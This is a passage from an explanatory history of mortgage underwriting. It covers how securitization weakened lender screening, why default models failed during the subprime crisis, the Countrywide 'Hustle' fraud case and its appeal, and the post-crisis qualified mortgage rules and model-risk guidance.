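A test using state laws was also inconclusive. Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending that, according to Keys and colleagues, drastically reduced subprime securitization. The jump at 620 returned soon after the states repealed the laws. But the laws also aimed to prevent defaults directly. For example, Georgia required lenders to certify that borrowers had received counseling before taking certain loans. Bubb and Kaufman also found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

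In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig later confined the claim to low-documentation subprime loans and argued that the time needed to sell a loan mattered as well as the chance of selling it. Bubb and Kaufman had already looked for a jump in selling times at 620 and found none of economic importance. Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger argument about this cutoff, but securitization could still have affected screening by making lenders less careful with borrowers at every score.

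Both sides accept that lenders' staff examined applications less carefully above a score of 620. The extra scrutiny below it seems to have worked, because borrowers just below 620 repaid slightly better than those just above it. This is more favorable to human judgment than Freddie Mac's test on Affordable Gold loans, perhaps because lenders, unlike Freddie Mac's reviewers, could ask the borrower new questions and refuse the loan. Differences in loan terms may explain some of the gap in repayment, however. Bubb and Kaufman found that terms associated with default, including the loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios, also changed at 620, although Keys and colleagues had found no such change.

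### Why a lender that sells may stop looking

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) models this incentive without relying on a cutoff. A lender sees an applicant's hard information for free and can pay for soft information, such as a loan officer's interview with the applicant. A buyer of the loan sees only the hard information and the interest rate, and cannot tell whether the interview took place.

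Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and down payment, and 15 of them would default. Interviews cost $500 each and let the lender identify and refuse ten of the 15. A loan that is repaid earns its owner $4,000, and one that defaults costs its owner $14,000. All these figures are invented.

| What happens to the loans | Lender's profit with interviews | Lender's profit without interviews |
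|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps them | $220,000 | $130,000 |
| Lender sells them to investors who believe it conducts interviews | $220,000 | $300,000 |
| Lender sells them to investors who believe it does not | $67,000 | $130,000 |

A lender that keeps its loans should pay for the interviews, because the ten defaults they prevent would cost far more. If the lender sells its loans to investors who believe it interviews everyone, they will pay a premium of $3,000 a loan. The lender can then earn more by skipping the interviews, since it saves $50,000 and collects the premium on the ten loans they would have screened out. Investors who understand this will offer a premium of only $1,300 a loan. Interviews are still not worth their cost, because investors pay the same whether or not they took place. Although no one is deceived, the lender earns $130,000 instead of the $220,000 it would have earned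 by interviewing everyone and being believed.

A lender might sell only some of its loans, without knowing in advance which ones. In this example, interviews remain worthwhile as long as the lender expects to sell less than about 53 percent of its loans. Rajan and colleagues prove more generally that lenders collect soft information when the share sold is low enough and rely on hard information alone when it is high enough. The share of subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

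The collapse of the private market tested the same incentive in reverse. At the end of 2007, loans above Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's size limits became much harder to sell, while smaller loans did not. Choi and Kim (2020), in *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?*, found that lenders then spent significantly longer on applications for the larger loans than for the smaller ones. The gap widened most at banks that had less capital, had relied more on selling loans, or were larger. This is better evidence than the jump at 620 because the change in the market mainly affected one of the two groups of loans.

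In *Screen More, Sell Later*, Adelino, Wei and Zhao (2026) found that mortgages that took longer to process were less likely to default. Lenders spent more time on loans that looked riskier on paper, so the slower loans should have defaulted more often. Lenders therefore probably learned something useful in the extra time. Processing time is only a rough measure of care, though, because an application can wait in a queue.

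### Interest rates follow the recorded facts

Rajan and colleagues could not observe soft information directly, so they looked for signs that it was disappearing. They used records covering over 90 percent of securitized subprime loans and focused on loans for home purchases from 1997 to 2006. For each year, they measured the share of the variation in interest rates that they could explain with just the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. This share, called R², would be 100 percent if the two numbers determined every borrower's rate.

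Credit scores and down payments explained about 3 percent of the variation in subprime interest rates (the R²) in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. In 1997, two borrowers with the same score and down payment could pay very different rates, presumably because lenders were considering other things. When Rajan and colleagues added the type of loan and its level of documentation, the R² was about 5 percent in 1997 and about 57 percent in 2006.

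Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also moved closer together, especially among riskier borrowers. For scores from 500 to 599, the standard deviation of interest rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year, compared with 0.05 points for scores of 600 and above. This fits the theory, because soft information is more useful when the recorded facts leave more doubt.

In the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) report that interest rates became a worse guide to who would default as securitization increased. This is evidence against a less worrying explanation for the rise in R², suggested by Poon's account, that lenders were only learning to price loans by score. Better pricing would raise R² even if lenders' staff still investigated every borrower before approving a loan, but it should also have made interest rates a better guide to who would default.

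The figures on interest rates and prediction errors are from the 2009 draft. The published abstract keeps the main conclusion but describes the missing information as anything relevant to credit that lenders did not report to investors. This corrects the draft, because some of the missing information was not soft. Lenders could verify it, but they gained nothing from doing so if it would not affect the price of the loan.

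### A default model that learned from screened borrowers

In the invented example, a lender that interviews applicants makes 90 loans, and five of them (5.6 percent) default. A statistician who studied those loans would conclude that 5.6 percent of borrowers with this score and down payment default. When lenders stop interviewing applicants, 15 of 100 borrowers with the same score and down payment default. The 5.6 percent rate, like Freddie Mac's records of "cautioned" loans, covered only borrowers whom a person had also approved.

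To look for this kind of failure, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized an average of about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and documentation level, much as rating agencies' models did. The researchers then used the model to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006.

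The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew. For loans made in 2004, the actual default rate was 13.9 percent, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The table gives the average error for the next two years and the results of two adjustments. One refitted the model each year with newer loans, and the other added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan.

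| Average underprediction of the default rate, in percentage points | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Model refitted each year, with house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues report that about half of the refitted model's error remains after controlling for house prices (59 percent for 2005 loans and 40 percent for 2006 loans). For the 2006 loans, that is only about a quarter of the original model's error. Falling house prices were therefore a major cause of the defaults, but the model still missed a substantial number after accounting for prices.

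It is uncertain how much of this remainder came from lost information. The house price test is strict in one respect, because it gives the model future prices that no forecaster could have known. But the model's estimate of how prices affect default was based on years when prices were mostly rising, so it may have understated how much a fall would increase defaults. State averages also hide neighborhoods where prices fell further.

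The errors on earlier loans are more telling, because the model predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004 even though house prices kept rising for two years after those loans were made. Adding house prices to the model barely changed the errors for those years, and slightly increased them for 2002 and 2003.

The errors also fit the theory's predictions. They were larger for borrowers with low scores and small down payments. For 2006 loans, a score about 70 points higher reduced the error by roughly a third. From 2003 onward, the errors were substantially larger for low-documentation loans than for full-documentation loans, although both were concentrated in largely the same ZIP codes and so faced similar local economies. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used earlier loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000. Securitization was still low in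 both periods, and the average error was close to zero.

They considered whether cheaper funding could have led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. In that case, rates at a given score should have spread out as lenders charged the riskier borrowers more, but rates moved closer together. They also considered whether borrowers had learned to inflate their credit scores temporarily. Scores should then have dropped soon after borrowers got their loans, especially among people with low scores, but such drops were more common among people with high scores.

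These checks make the explanation plausible but don't prove that lost soft information caused all of the remaining error. Rajan and colleagues had no data on how much each lender securitized, so they relied on a market-wide trend, and anything else that worsened lending in those years could have contributed. Their definition of soft information is also broad enough to include signs that an appraiser has inflated a house's value, so some of the error may come from false data in the loan files.

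### Why more data did not solve the problem

Economists call this kind of failure an example of the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in past data can break down when people change their behavior. In subprime lending, wider acceptance of scores and models made it easier to sell loans without soft information. As lenders sold more loans, they had less reason to collect that information. The models didn't include it, but their accuracy had depended on lenders collecting it. A model that was accurate when people also did their own checks could therefore become inaccurate once it replaced those checks.

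Rajan and colleagues warn that using a longer loan history, a form of the usual response to a doubtful model, which is to collect more data, can make this problem worse. The added loans come from the period when lenders were still screening carefully, so they pull the predictions further toward the old default rates.

Refitting the model with recent loans helps only after enough of those loans have had time to default. To predict defaults on 2006 loans, the refitted model in the table used two years of results from loans made in 2005, which were not complete until the end of 2007. A real lender or rating agency would have had to use older loans, and its errors would probably have been larger. The monitoring that bank regulators required, which compared predicted with actual defaults, had the same delay.

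Rajan and colleagues suggest that anyone relying on a default model should be especially conservative while lenders' behavior is changing, but they found little sign that the rating agencies had been. The safest subprime securities were cushioned by other investors in the same pool, who would absorb the first losses. If the agencies had anticipated the problem, they should have required larger cushions for pools where the old relationships were failing most badly. Among pools of loans from 2005 and 2006, the size of the cushion was at best weakly related to the size of the model's error. S&P raised its predicted defaults for no-documentation loans by about 60 percent in November 2007, after major subprime lenders had already gone bankrupt.

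## 2007 to 2011: what failed in the mortgage crisis, the models or the people around them

Subprime borrowers were already defaulting in large numbers when S&P raised its predictions in November 2007. House prices had been falling since 2006. In September 2008, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. At least four things could have gone wrong with underwriting. The default models may have been wrong, or lenders may have entered false information into sound models. People may have waived rules that would have kept bad loans out, or almost everyone may have believed that house prices would keep rising.

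These explanations have different implications for automation. If the models misjudged borrowers, closer human review of each file might have helped. If the inputs were false, lenders needed people to check the facts. If people waived the rules, that is a reason to limit their discretion. If the main fault was a shared belief about house prices, neither underwriters nor software could have found the error by examining applications.

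### House prices and the default models

A forecast of mortgage losses depends on an assumption about future house prices. It can fail because the model misjudges how borrowers respond when prices fall, or because the people using it don't expect prices to fall. Forecasts by Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt in 2008, help separate these two errors. In August 2005 its analysts estimated the losses on a pool of subprime loans under five scenarios and gave each a probability. Gerardi, Lehnert and other Federal Reserve economists discuss these forecasts in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008).

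| House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The expected loss, weighted by these probabilities, is about 6 percent. In the worst scenario, which the analysts called a "meltdown", the same loans lose nearly three times as much. That scenario assumed three years of 5 percent declines, which would lower prices by 14 percent, but national prices eventually fell by about a quarter. The analysts understood that falling prices would be very costly, but they thought a fall was unlikely.

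One bank's forecast can't show that every model was adequate. Rajan and colleagues found that a default model predicted too few defaults even when they gave it the actual house prices, probably in part because lenders had stopped screening borrowers as carefully. But the Lehman figures show that investors could have had a roughly adequate model and still bought the loans if they believed prices would rise.

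Returning to manual underwriting would not have corrected this belief. An underwriter examines one household and one house, and an appraisal estimates the house's current value. Underwriting software has the same limitation. It can rank applicants correctly while falling prices raise the default rate at every score, the kind of failure the OCC had warned banks about in 1997.

Rising house prices hid other mistakes. A borrower who couldn't afford the payments could sell the house or refinance, so a false income or a waived guideline often cost the lender nothing. Lenders therefore had few losses to show them that their checks had weakened.

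### Incomes that nobody checked

For a stated-income loan, the lender uses the income the borrower claims without asking for proof, and an underwriting system treats this number like any other. The invented couple from the first section earn $3,500 a month and pay $400 a month on other debts. If they claim to earn $4,500, they can take on a housing payment of $1,220 and stay at the old limit of 36 percent of income for all debts. Those payments would take 46 percent of their true income. The software does the arithmetic correctly, but its recommendation is based on a false income.

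Many borrowers seem to have exaggerated their incomes. In 2006 the Mortgage Asset Research Institute, a company that tracked mortgage fraud, reported on a lender that had compared 100 stated incomes with tax records. About 90 percent of the borrowers had overstated their income by at least 5 percent, and almost 60 percent by more than half. One lender's sample of 100 is too small to give a rate for the whole market, but exaggeration on this scale is hard to explain as rounding or forgetfulness.

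It is less clear how much the false incomes added to defaults. Freddie Mac's modelers had found that the debt-to-income ratio was a weak predictor of default, which suggests that errors in it should do limited harm, but they had studied loans from years when lenders usually checked incomes. Those lenders would have approved few households whose debts took 60 or 70 percent of their income, so a model fitted to the loans would have had little data on them. Stated-income lending let such households get loans, and their false incomes made them look like ordinary borrowers in the data.

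Fannie Mae left it to lenders to prevent this. Cote's *Opinion & Order*, a December 2014 ruling in a lawsuit over mortgage securities, quotes Fannie Mae's guide for Desktop Underwriter users. In the guide, Fannie Mae told lenders to check the file for contradictory information that the software had not analyzed. It also described the software as a complement to "the considered judgment of experienced underwriters", even though many lenders no longer had underwriters look at approved loans.

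### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

Countrywide, which developed CLUES in the early 1990s, is the best-documented example of what can happen when a lender removes the people who check the inputs. Its Full Spectrum Lending division specialized in subprime loans until that market collapsed in 2007, then turned to prime loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Most of the details come from a lawsuit in which the government accused Countrywide of defrauding the two companies. *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (Bharara, Armand and colleagues, 2015) gives the government's account of the trial evidence, which the bank disputed in important respects.

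Before August 2007, a clerk called a loan processor entered the borrower's information into CLUES. If CLUES returned "accept", the processor sent the file to an underwriter, who validated the data, confirmed that the borrower had met any conditions of the approval, and cleared the loan to close. CLUES had already assessed the credit risk, so the underwriter mainly checked that the assessment was based on correct information.

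In August 2007 the division introduced a faster process called the High Speed Swim Lane, or HSSL, which employees nicknamed the "Hustle". Loans were to "move forward, never backward", according to internal documents cited by the U.S. Department of Justice. When CLUES accepted a loan, no underwriter had to see the file. The processor who had entered the data now also validated it, cleared the conditions and approved the loan to close.

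Countrywide had already funded loans on the approval of CLUES alone in the 1990s, but the division also changed how it paid processors. Rebecca Mairone, its chief operating officer, suspended a rule that cut processors' pay if reviewers gave their loans poor quality ratings. From August 1, 2007, the division paid bonuses for speed and for the number of loans funded, with a target of 30 loans a month for each processor. It later lowered base pay, which made the bonuses more important. Processors therefore lost no pay for ignoring a problem in a file, and raising it would delay a loan that counted toward a bonus.

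Many processors also lacked the training for their new work. The division gave them underwriting authority without requiring basic underwriter training, and some had to judge whether a borrower's stated income was reasonable. It eventually trained them to review files, but relaxed the requirements because too few could pass.

Early on, Edward O'Donnell, whose complaint later started the lawsuit, forwarded to Mairone his colleagues' concern that the company would "just fund everything and worry about it later". She replied, "sounds like it may work." The division tested the process on a group of pilot loans but measured only speed and the number of loans funded. After quality reviewers flagged over 40 percent of the pilot loans as high risk, managers extended the process to more loans, including stated-income loans.

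On November 29, 2007, Mairone further ordered reviewers to send their quality reports only to her and to stop notifying processors of their errors, though reviewers kept finding problems. The division also dropped the mandatory checklists that had guided processors through underwriting tasks. Countrywide thus weakened its system-level oversight a few months after removing underwriters from individual cases.

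### How many of the loans were defective

Several groups measured the quality of these loans and found defect rates from under 10 percent to over 80 percent. They examined different loans at different stages and did not all define a defect the same way. Rakoff, the trial judge, summarized much of the evidence in *Memorandum Order* (2015). *Reply Brief of Defendants-Appellants* (Strassberg, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) gives the case for Bank of America, which had acquired Countrywide in 2008. National Mortgage Professional's *BofA Busted by Department of Justice for Hustling GSEs* (2012) reports the figures for January 2008, which the government alleged in its original complaint.

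| Who measured | Which loans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full Spectrum's quality assurance staff | HSSL pilot loans, before funding | 41% high risk |
| Full Spectrum's quality assurance staff | HSSL loans in fall 2007, before funding | over 80% high risk |
| A pre-funding quality review at Full Spectrum | Loans in January 2008 | 57% defective; nearly 70% of stated-income loans |
| Countrywide's corporate quality control, initial finding | Full Spectrum loans in early 2008, including some non-HSSL loans | about 30% severely unsatisfactory |
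| Countrywide's corporate quality control, final finding | Full Spectrum loans in early 2008 | 9.8% materially defective |
| The government's experts | A sample of 526 loans that they classified as HSSL, after sale | 42.8% materially defective |
| The bank's expert, using the government experts' results | Full Spectrum's non-HSSL loans, after sale | about 41% materially defective |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Samples of loans bought from all lenders | 18–25% with material defects |

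The highest rates come from reviews before funding, when staff could still have corrected the problems. Rakoff noted that staff corrected only 5 percent of the errors behind the "high risk" findings before funding. This weakens the bank's argument that the reviews measured compliance with procedures and did not show the quality of the loans that Countrywide eventually sold.

The fall from about 30 percent to 9.8 percent in early 2008 is harder to interpret. Full Spectrum could contest corporate quality control's findings, and it paid its employees bonuses for getting them overturned. According to the government's complaint, the division could reverse a finding that a stated income was unreasonable if the reviewers couldn't prove the income was false. That burden of proof was misplaced, because the lender had never asked the borrower for the documents that would settle the question.

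Strassberg and colleagues responded that the 30 percent figure was a preliminary result for a small subset of loans. They pointed out that only the independent quality control group could change a rating, and its staff received no bonus for doing so. Some rebuttals were probably justified, for example when a missing document turned up. But the government's experts later found defects in 42.8 percent of their sample, so the final figure of 9.8 percent is hard to accept unless the two groups used very different standards.

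The comparison with non-HSSL loans is the most serious weakness in the government's case. If about 41 percent of those loans were also defective, removing the underwriters may have made little difference. The government's estimate for HSSL loans has a sampling error of roughly four percentage points in either direction, so the two-point gap is no evidence that the new process was worse. The jury did not hear this comparison because Rakoff excluded it as irrelevant to whether Countrywide had committed fraud.

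The two sides also disagreed about why the government's statistician, Charles Cowan, had stopped the loan review after 526 of the 600 sampled HSSL loans. Cowan told the jury that finishing would not have materially changed the result. Strassberg and colleagues quoted testimony he had given earlier, outside the jury's presence, that "we hadn't found a difference between Hustle, non-Hustle." Bharara and colleagues replied that Cowan had not analyzed the non-HSSL loans and that the review was still statistically valid.

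Bharara and colleagues gave a better answer to the comparison itself, writing that by December 2007 Full Spectrum had extended similar practices to its field branches, such as having processors do underwriting tasks. The bonuses for speed and the suspension of quality penalties applied throughout the division. If so, many of the comparison loans had lost the same safeguards. The bank maintained that the field branches did not use the HSSL process, and that the government's experts had wrongly counted at least 11,000 field-branch loans as HSSL loans.

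The evidence is strong that Countrywide ignored many defects its own reviewers found, but weaker that removing the underwriters caused those defects. The government had testimony that the old process produced good loans, but it had no review of a sample of Full Spectrum's prime loans from before August 2007 by the experts' standards, which would have helped settle the question. The evidence is also of little use for judging the quality of CLUES, because a loan file can be defective even if the software would have judged an accurate version correctly.

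### The verdict and the appeal

On October 23, 2013, the jury found that Countrywide and Mairone had committed fraud, and that Bank of America was liable as Countrywide's successor. In July 2014 Rakoff imposed a penalty of $1.27 billion on the bank and $1 million on Mairone. He began with the amount that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid for the HSSL loans and left out the 11,000 or so loans from field branches. This left $2.96 billion, which he multiplied by the experts' defect rate:

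$2.96 billion × 42.81% ≈ $1.27 billion

A government economist estimated the two companies' losses, which the penalty did not measure, at $864 million, based on the unpaid balances of the loans when they defaulted. That is about 17 percent of the $5.02 billion the companies had paid for all the loans the government classified as HSSL. They would have recovered part of the unpaid balances by selling the houses, and the bank argued that their actual losses were much smaller than the amount they paid.

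On May 23, 2016, a federal appeals court reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to rule for the defendants. Orrick's *Second Circuit Reverses SDNY Judgment* (2016) explains that the decision depended on when Countrywide had intended to deceive. Countrywide had promised in its contracts to sell loans of "investment quality". The court reasoned that breaking such a promise is fraud only if the lender already intended to break it when it signed the contract.

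Suppose a lender signs a contract in 2005 sincerely intending to deliver good loans, but knowingly delivers bad ones two years later. It has deliberately broken its contract, but its original promise was not a lie. The government had not tried to prove that Countrywide intended to break its promises when it made them, and had not based its case on any later false statements outside the contracts.

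The appeals court rejected the fraud claim for lack of proof about intent and left the other issues in the appeal unresolved, including how to calculate the penalty. It did not find that the loans were good or that the process was sound, so the reversal shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the defect rate. The reversal does show how hard it can be to hold a company responsible for a badly run decision process. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could still demand repurchases, but only for defects they found after buying the loans. They bought too many loans to review each one beforehand, and Countrywide had reported only six defective HSSL loans to them.

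### Failed loans that people accepted

In the market for private securities, people often accepted loans despite clear warnings about them. Banks that bought mortgages to securitize hired outside firms to review samples. Clayton Holdings, one of the largest of these firms, compared each sampled loan with the lender's guidelines. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, published Clayton's results in its 2011 report.

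Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans from January 2006 to June 2007. Of these, 54 percent met the guidelines, and another 18 percent did not fully meet them but had enough compensating strengths. The other 28 percent failed. Clayton's clients accepted 39 percent of the failed loans by waiver, or about 11 percent of all the loans reviewed.

By the OCC's definition, this was a low-side override rate of 39 percent, nearly four times the rumored 10 percent limit. People overrode the warnings this often even though the guidelines already allowed for compensating strengths. Some waivers were probably reasonable, since a loan can be rejected over a missing document that the lender later provides. But people were using their discretion to admit loans that other people had rejected, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the crisis happened because rigid software had pushed human judgment aside.

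The loans that Clayton never saw may have been a larger problem. Suppose a bank buys a pool of 1,000 loans and has 100 of them reviewed. At Clayton's average rates, 28 fail, and the bank waives 11 and sends 17 back. If the sample was typical, another 252 bad loans remain among the 900 that nobody reviewed. Banks sometimes chose riskier loans for their samples, so the number could be lower, but it would probably still be much greater than the 11 the bank waived.

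A bank that saw a failure rate of 28 percent should have reviewed the rest of the pool or refused to buy it. According to the Commission, firms often used the findings to negotiate a lower price instead. They also did not pass Clayton's results on to the investors who bought the securities. Sampling is a form of system-level oversight, and it can protect a buyer only if a bad result changes how the cases outside the sample are handled.

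### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac compared with private securities

Loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, most of which had gone through the two companies' automated underwriting software, performed much better than loans in private securities. This suggests that automated underwriting was not the main cause of the crisis. Among loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660, the Commission found that 6.2 percent of those bought or guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those in private securities.

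The difference also suggests that falling house prices were not the only cause of delinquency, since prices fell for both groups of loans. Private lending was more concentrated in some of the places where they fell furthest, such as parts of California, but this alone is unlikely to explain a delinquency rate more than four times as high. The loans themselves must have differed, even among borrowers with similar credit scores. Private pools contained more loans with adjustable rates and unverified incomes, the kind of layered risk that had worried lenders in the 1990s.

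Many private lenders also used automated underwriting, however, so this is not a comparison between software and people. Cote described Custom Desktop Underwriter, a version of Fannie Mae's system that let lenders write their own rules, including rules for loans that did not meet Fannie Mae's standards. A lender could use the same kind of technology to apply strict or very loose rules.

The two markets also had different incentives. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed the loans they securitized, while the banks in the lawsuit, as Cote noted, passed the risk of default on to investors. Freddie Mac also offered Loan Prospector only to prime lenders that had passed its approval process. Its choice of lenders, the rules it wrote and its stake in the results could each explain part of the lower delinquency rate, and the comparison can't separate them from the quality of its model.

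The figures show that lenders could use automated underwriting for most of a very large market without producing default rates like those in private securities. They don't show whether human underwriters would have done better or worse with the same applicants. Answering that would require comparing loans that people approved with similar loans that software approved under the same rules and incentives.

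Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed even though their mortgages defaulted at a far lower rate than those in the private market. They had guaranteed trillions of dollars of mortgages with very little capital to absorb losses, so even that lower rate was enough to ruin them. They had also bought riskier loans directly and invested in other companies' mortgage securities, of which they held about $350 billion at the peak in 2005. By the end of 2011, the Treasury had provided them with $183 billion.

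## 2010 to 2022: new rules after the crisis, and how much they relied on the software

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, a lender must determine, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower can repay before making a mortgage. Congress did not require lenders to return to having underwriters assess each loan, and left them free to use software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which the act created, wrote the detailed rules, and these took effect in January 2014.

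The lender must consider the borrower's income, debts, employment and credit history, and must check the figures it relies on against third-party records, so it can no longer accept a stated income without verifying it. A lender that breaks the rule may owe the borrower damages, and a borrower facing foreclosure can raise the violation as a defense.

The rules do not require a person to make the determination. The CFPB's official interpretation lists facts that may count for or against a lender. Using "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound models" counts in its favor, and regulators had long used almost the same words to define an acceptable credit scoring system. Applying standards inconsistently counts against it. Neither fact is conclusive, and lenders don't have to use a model.

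But suppose an underwriter approves a borrower whom the model rejected, and the borrower soon defaults. The borrower's lawyer can point to the early default and the exception. If the underwriter had refused the loan, the borrower would have had no claim under this law. Fair-lending examinations had already made exceptions in a borrower's favor risky, and the new rule made them riskier.

### The 43 percent limit

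A lender can't be sure in advance that a court will find its determination reasonable, so Congress created the "qualified mortgage", a type of loan that courts presume meets the requirement. It cannot have interest-only payments, a growing balance or a term of more than 30 years, and its fees generally cannot exceed 3 percent of the loan. The presumption is conclusive if the loan's annual percentage rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark for comparable prime loans. Above that, the borrower can try to rebut it.

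The standard version of the qualified mortgage capped the borrower's debt-to-income ratio at 43 percent. The CFPB wanted a clear line, and the Federal Housing Administration had used 43 percent for years as a general boundary of affordability.

The limit brought back the kind of cutoff that default models had replaced in the 1990s, when debt-to-income ratios turned out to add little to the models' predictions. However, the CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) links higher ratios to more delinquency, even after adjusting for other borrower characteristics, although the strength of the link varied with the economy.

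The law also has a different purpose from a default model. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender may have broken the rule even if the borrower paid on time for years but did so only by going without necessities such as food and heat. A default model would count that loan as a success. This is a good reason to look at income separately, but a single percentage is a crude way to do it. At the 43 percent limit, a household earning $3,000 a month has $1,710 left after debt payments and before taxes, while one earning $15,000 has $8,550.

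### An exemption that depended on the software

The invented couple's housing payment and other debts would take 37 percent of their $3,500 monthly income. A student loan payment of $300 a month would raise that to 46 percent, and their mortgage would not meet the standard definition.

However, the CFPB temporarily exempted loans from the 43 percent limit if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy them while the government controlled the two companies. These loans had to meet the same restrictions on fees and features, but the companies' own underwriting standards replaced the limit. If Desktop Underwriter approved the couple's application and found the loan eligible for purchase, it could become a qualified mortgage. If it also had an ordinary interest rate, the couple could not later argue in court that the lender had ignored their ability to repay.

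When the CFPB proposed instructions for lenders in 2013, it specified that they must meet any conditions the software attached to its approval. Underwriters could establish eligibility from the companies' written guidelines instead of the software, but the companies used their software for most of their business.

Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac had to buy the loan, so a bank could run a loan it meant to keep through the software just to gain the legal protection. The CFPB found signs that by 2016 lenders were increasingly doing this for borrowers with high debt-to-income ratios, and perhaps for the self-employed, but it cautioned that other market trends might explain some of the change.

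The CFPB had expected the role of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to shrink as the market recovered, but their share of home purchase loans of up to $417,000 without government backing rose slightly, from 69 percent in 2013 to 71 percent in 2017. One attraction for lenders was that the companies' guidelines were more detailed. Fannie Mae devoted 108 pages to calculating income and debt and Freddie Mac devoted 125, while the CFPB's standards took 11 pages and lenders complained that they were ambiguous. The companies also updated their guidelines often, while the CFPB left its standards essentially unchanged.

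Those updates could change which loans had legal protection without any change to the CFPB's rule. Until July 2017, Desktop Underwriter accepted debt-to-income ratios above 45 percent only if the borrower had at least 12 months of reserves and met a loan-to-value requirement. Fannie Mae had added these conditions to the model's assessment. It then removed them and relied on the model's assessment for ratios up to 50 percent. Loans with ratios above 45 percent grew from 6 percent of its purchases in June to 19 percent in December. This was more than Fannie Mae had expected, and in March 2018 it tightened the software again to limit loans that combined several risks.

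Before that, the exemption seems to have largely canceled the 43 percent limit for loans the companies could buy. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2018) found that the share of these loans with high ratios did not change significantly between 2013 and 2014–2016.

The CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020) estimated that about 957,000 loans made in 2018, or 16 percent of first mortgages, were qualified mortgages only because the exemption waived the 43 percent limit. That estimate leaves out borrowers below the limit whose income records did not meet the CFPB's standards. According to Mortgage News Daily's *CoreLogic Estimates the Loan Volume Enabled by GSE Patch*, the data company CoreLogic put the total at roughly $260 billion of lending that year, with a range of $200 billion to $320 billion.

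### What lenders did without the exemption

If a loan was too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy and the borrower's debt-to-income ratio was above 43 percent, the lender generally had to be ready to defend its own judgment that the borrower could repay. Most lenders preferred to avoid this. Using application records from nine large lenders, the CFPB estimated that the rule eliminated 63 to 70 percent of the home purchase loans they would otherwise have approved for such borrowers from 2014 to 2016. That was about 10,000 loans, or 1.5 to 2 percent of the nine lenders' home purchase lending.

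Delinquencies did not fall among the borrowers who were still approved, which suggests that the lenders were not screening out the weakest applicants. Approval rates also fell at every level of income and credit score. The CFPB inferred that lenders were mainly avoiding lawsuits. It estimated that the nine lenders gave up $20 million to $26 million a year in profits, or roughly $6,000 to $8,000 for each loan they didn't make.

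The delinquency evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about 0.6 percent of these loans had gone seriously late before the rule, which left little room for improvement. Lenders also had to hold extra capital against loans that were not qualified mortgages. But fear of liability is still a plausible explanation, even though the CFPB had brought no enforcement actions under the rule by January 2019. Refinance lending to high-ratio borrowers also supports this explanation, because it fell in 2014 and then gradually recovered, and these borrowers already had a mortgage payment record that a lender could use in its defense.

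### A test based on price

In December 2020, the CFPB replaced the 43 percent limit with a limit on the loan's price. For most loans, the annual percentage rate must be less than 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark. If the benchmark were 4 percent and the couple paid 4.6 percent, their lender would have conclusive protection. At 5.8 percent the couple could try to rebut the presumption, and at 6.5 percent there would be no presumption. The lender must still verify their income and debts and consider how much they would have left to live on, but no particular debt-to-income ratio disqualifies the loan.

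The new definition became mandatory on October 1, 2022, according to the software vendor Ellie Mae's *ATR/QM Management*, and the exemption ended with it. Eligibility for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac no longer gives a loan legal protection directly. But a borrower approved by their software can usually get a standard loan at an ordinary price, which meets the new definition. The CFPB estimated that the version it first proposed would have covered 943,000 of the roughly 957,000 loans that had needed the exemption.

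A price test works only if lenders charge more for riskier loans. During the subprime boom, interest rates became worse at predicting who would default. If investors underestimate risk again, lenders can offer risky loans at lower rates, and more of those loans will qualify just when borrowers most need the protection.

A companion rule let certain fixed-rate loans qualify for the protection later, generally after the lender had kept the loan for three years while the borrower made the payments. The payment record then serves as the evidence of ability to repay, so it matters little whether a person or a model made the original decision.

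### Supervising the model

Bank regulators had meanwhile expanded their requirements for models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, covers all of a bank's models, including those for credit decisions. Its main principle is "effective challenge", which means that informed people with no stake in a model should look for its weaknesses and have the incentives, competence and influence to get them fixed. Countrywide's quality reviewers had the competence to find defects in its loans but lacked the influence to stop the company from selling those loans.

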